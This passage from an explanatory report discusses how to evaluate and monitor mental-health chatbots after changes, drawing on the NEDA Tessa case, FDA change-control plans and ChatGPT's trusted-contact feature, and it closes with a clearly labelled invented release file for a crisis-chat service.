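NEDA said it had not known about the generative feature and would never have approved it. Cass said NEDA's contract covered the change. Neither account mentions a new study of Tessa before the feature reached users.

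Besides the new feature, NEDA's use of Tessa differed from the trial in its users and purpose. The trial excluded women who already appeared to have an eating disorder, whereas NEDA's website attracted people like Maxwell. It tested a prevention course, not a replacement for a helpline. Ellen Fitzsimmons-Craft, one of Tessa's designers, told Fortune that the chatbot was never an open-ended tool for people who wanted a listening ear. The trial would therefore not have supported the use that NEDA's email suggested, even if Cass had never changed the software.

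The scripts may have changed too. In October 2022 the head of another eating disorders group complained that Tessa had told her to choose "healthy" snacks over "unhealthy" ones. Cass said this reply was prewritten, but Fitzsimmons-Craft said her team hadn't written it. The wording was quickly removed. The complaint came seven months before Maxwell tried Tessa, and it should also have led NEDA or Cass to compare the live product with the tested one.

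Evaluation can continue after release, as it did for another eating disorders chatbot. After studying their scripted chatbot in a research setting, Sharp, Marini and colleagues (2026, *Body Image and Eating Disorder Education Chatbot, JEM, in Australia and Canada*) surveyed its real-world users.

### Tying a claim to the tested version

"Clinically proven" is too vague because it doesn't identify what the trial tested. A narrower claim would be that adults who used version 4 overnight, with a counselor monitoring the chat, felt less distressed after 15 minutes than adults who waited.

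To support such a claim, the developer needs a record of everything that could affect the result. This includes the exact model, its standing instructions and safety filter, what it remembers about users, and any on-screen banners. It also includes the users' ages, language and level of risk, how they reached the service, and how many counselors were on duty. If the live service differs from this record, the developer must explain why the evidence still applies.

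An organization that buys a chatbot should put the same details in its contract. The contract should require the supplier to give notice of any change and wait for approval, except for an urgent safety fix, and should state who will test the new version. These terms might have prevented the dispute between NEDA and Cass.

Re-testing after changes is harder when a service runs on another company's model. Covington notes that the FDA expects the maker to evaluate the finished device, not just the model underneath it. The agency has also asked how makers could detect changes to those models. One simple method is to run the same test conversations every day and investigate any sudden difference in the replies.

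### Which changes call for re-testing

Zuckerman told the FDA's advisers that evaluating constantly changing systems is nearly impossible. Jacobson thought developers should keep testing their own systems while the FDA audits how they do it. Leo Celi and another speaker from MIT wanted companies to give independent researchers direct access so they could run tests too. Independent access would be a useful check on Jacobson's approach, since a developer has an interest in its own system passing.

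The FDA already has a procedure for planned changes. In a predetermined change control plan, a manufacturer specifies in advance what it may alter and how it will check the result. If the agency authorizes the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application. A developer outside the FDA's jurisdiction could write a similar plan, such as this one:

| Change | Minimum test before general use |
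|---|---|
| Crisis numbers or banner text | Check every number and link in each region |
| Model instructions or safety filter | Run all the simulated conversations on the complete product |
| Underlying model | Do the same, add clinician review and handover practice, then compare old and new versions in a small randomized rollout |
| Memory, voice or a new persona | Test long conversations, then run a supervised pilot |
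| New language, age group or level of risk | Write new scenarios and start again with a supervised pilot |
| Fewer counselors per chat | Practice handovers at the new workload |

Re-testing a chatbot's conduct can be inexpensive. Suppose the old version mishandles 1% of simulated crises and the developer wants to detect an increase to 2%. By the sample size formula for trials, the developer needs about 2,300 conversations with each version. At the VERA-MH price of about $220 for 200 conversations, testing both versions would cost around $5,100. The conversations should cover many scenarios.

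It is much harder to show that the chat still helps after an update. A developer can randomly give some users the new version and check that it is not much worse than the old one, but small losses can accumulate over several updates. Suppose the trial version lowered distress by 1 point compared with no chat, and the developer accepts any update that is at most 0.25 points worse than the previous version. Four updates in a row could pass, and the fourth might be no better than no chat. The developer should therefore compare each update with the trial version while it is still available. After that, the developer needs a new comparison or a narrower claim.

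### What to track after release

Missed crises are the most urgent thing to track. To find them, clinicians should read a random sample of conversations that the software did not flag, a step the Ash audit did not include.

The developer should also decide in advance how many failures will trigger an investigation. Suppose clinicians review 300 conversations with real risk each week, and the system normally misses 1% of crises, so they would expect to find three misses. If eight or more misses in a week trigger an alarm, chance alone will set it off about once every 84 weeks. If the true miss rate rises to 3%, the alarm will go off in about two weeks out of three. A lower threshold would catch problems sooner but cause more false alarms. The developer can investigate a single serious miss without waiting for the alarm.

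Other measures require contact with users. A developer should ask a random sample of users how distressed they are after a chat and again a week later, and report how many feel worse. It should also find out how many people reach the counselor or service the chatbot referred them to, how long they wait, and whether heavy users are spending less time with other people. It should break the results down by age, language and level of risk. National death rates are too insensitive to replace any of these measures.

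Users, families and clinicians also need an easy way to report harm, and someone outside the product team should read the reports. They can reveal types of failure that nobody thought to test for.

### Uptake of ChatGPT's trusted-contact feature

Some safeguards work only if users set them up. In 2026 OpenAI added a feature that lets users name a trusted person ChatGPT can contact if the user appears to be in distress. Chatterjee (2026) reports that the feature is hard to find and that setting it up may be challenging for someone in crisis (*NPR looked for ChatGPT's new crisis feature. It's hard to find*).

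The feature addresses a weakness of only recommending a hotline. Sophie Rottenberg, the woman who confided in the ChatGPT persona Harry, died by suicide in February 2025. According to NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026), ChatGPT had recommended 988, but it is unclear whether she contacted it. Her parents, best friend and therapist didn't know how serious the danger was. A message to one of them might have helped, but someone hiding suicidal thoughts from family may also decide not to name a contact.

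Suppose that 5% of users in crisis have set up the feature, that the software detects 80% of their crises, and that half of the contacts respond in time. The feature would get help to 2% of users in crisis. Perfect detection would raise this to 2.5%, while doubling the share who set it up would raise it to 4%. OpenAI would therefore need to measure how many users who later reach a crisis have set up the feature, not just how many of all users have.

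High uptake would not prove that the feature helps. Users who name a contact probably have more support already, so comparing them with everyone else would mislead. OpenAI could instead invite a random half of users to set it up, and later ask users from both halves who had been in crisis whether they had told anyone. Suppose the invitation raises uptake from 5% to 15%, and 40% of the additional users tell someone only because of the feature. The share who tell someone would then rise by 4 percentage points, perhaps from 30% to 34%. Detecting that rise would take answers from about 2,100 such users in each group, which is feasible for a service as large as ChatGPT.

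The study should also record harm. A contact might react angrily, call the police unnecessarily, or be part of the reason for the user's distress. Some users may stop mentioning suicidal thoughts because they fear ChatGPT will tell someone.

### A release file for an invented service

A release file lists each claim beside its evidence, so that a strong result on one claim can't hide the lack of evidence for another. The example below, including its results, is invented. In it, a hotline outside the 988 network wants to offer an AI chat service called Quayside overnight to adults waiting for a counselor. Users know that AI writes the replies, and they keep their place in line. A counselor follows each chat and can take over in the same window.

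| Claim | Evidence | Gap left | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| It recognizes a crisis or offers human help | No misses in 3,000 varied simulated conversations; the LLM judge catches about 80% of misses | The true rate could be about 1 in 800, and real users may be less direct | Accept for adults writing in English; review chats weekly |
| A counselor takes over within two minutes | 188 of 200 practice handovers (94%; 95% confidence interval 90% to 97%) | Each counselor followed no more than five chats | Accept with a limit of five chats per counselor |
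| It eases distress during the wait | Randomized trial with 400 answers per group; distress 0.6 points lower than with the waiting message (0.25 to 0.95) | 12% of participants didn't answer; nobody measured distress after 15 minutes | Allow a claim about the first 15 minutes only |
| It makes nobody worse | 7% felt worse with Quayside and 8% with the waiting message | The data allow an increase of up to 2.6 percentage points | Reject the claim; keep measuring |
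| It gets people into care | 31% of those who answered a survey had contacted a service | Only 40% answered, and there was no comparison group | Reject the claim; ask users for consent to follow-up |
| It works as well as a counselor | None | No trial has compared them | Don't reduce the number of counselors |
| It prevents suicide attempts | None | A trial would need thousands of people and a year of follow-up | Don't make the claim |

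The hotline approves a limited release for eight weeks. The evidence supports offering Quayside to people who would otherwise get a waiting message, but not using it to replace staff. With 40 crisis conversations a night, a miss rate of 1 in 800 would mean about 18 missed crises a year, so counselors must continue to follow every chat. If too few counselors are on duty, new users get the waiting message. The hotline's lawyers must separately confirm that the service is legal in each state where it will run.

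The approval covers only the model and settings in the file. In the sixth week, the supplier announces that it will retire the model in 60 days. The hotline repeats the simulated tests and practice handovers with the replacement, then randomly assigns consenting users to one version or the other while both are available. Until the hotline has the results of that comparison, it can't advertise that the new version eases distress. If the replacement fails the safety tests, or isn't ready when the old model is retired, users see the waiting message again.
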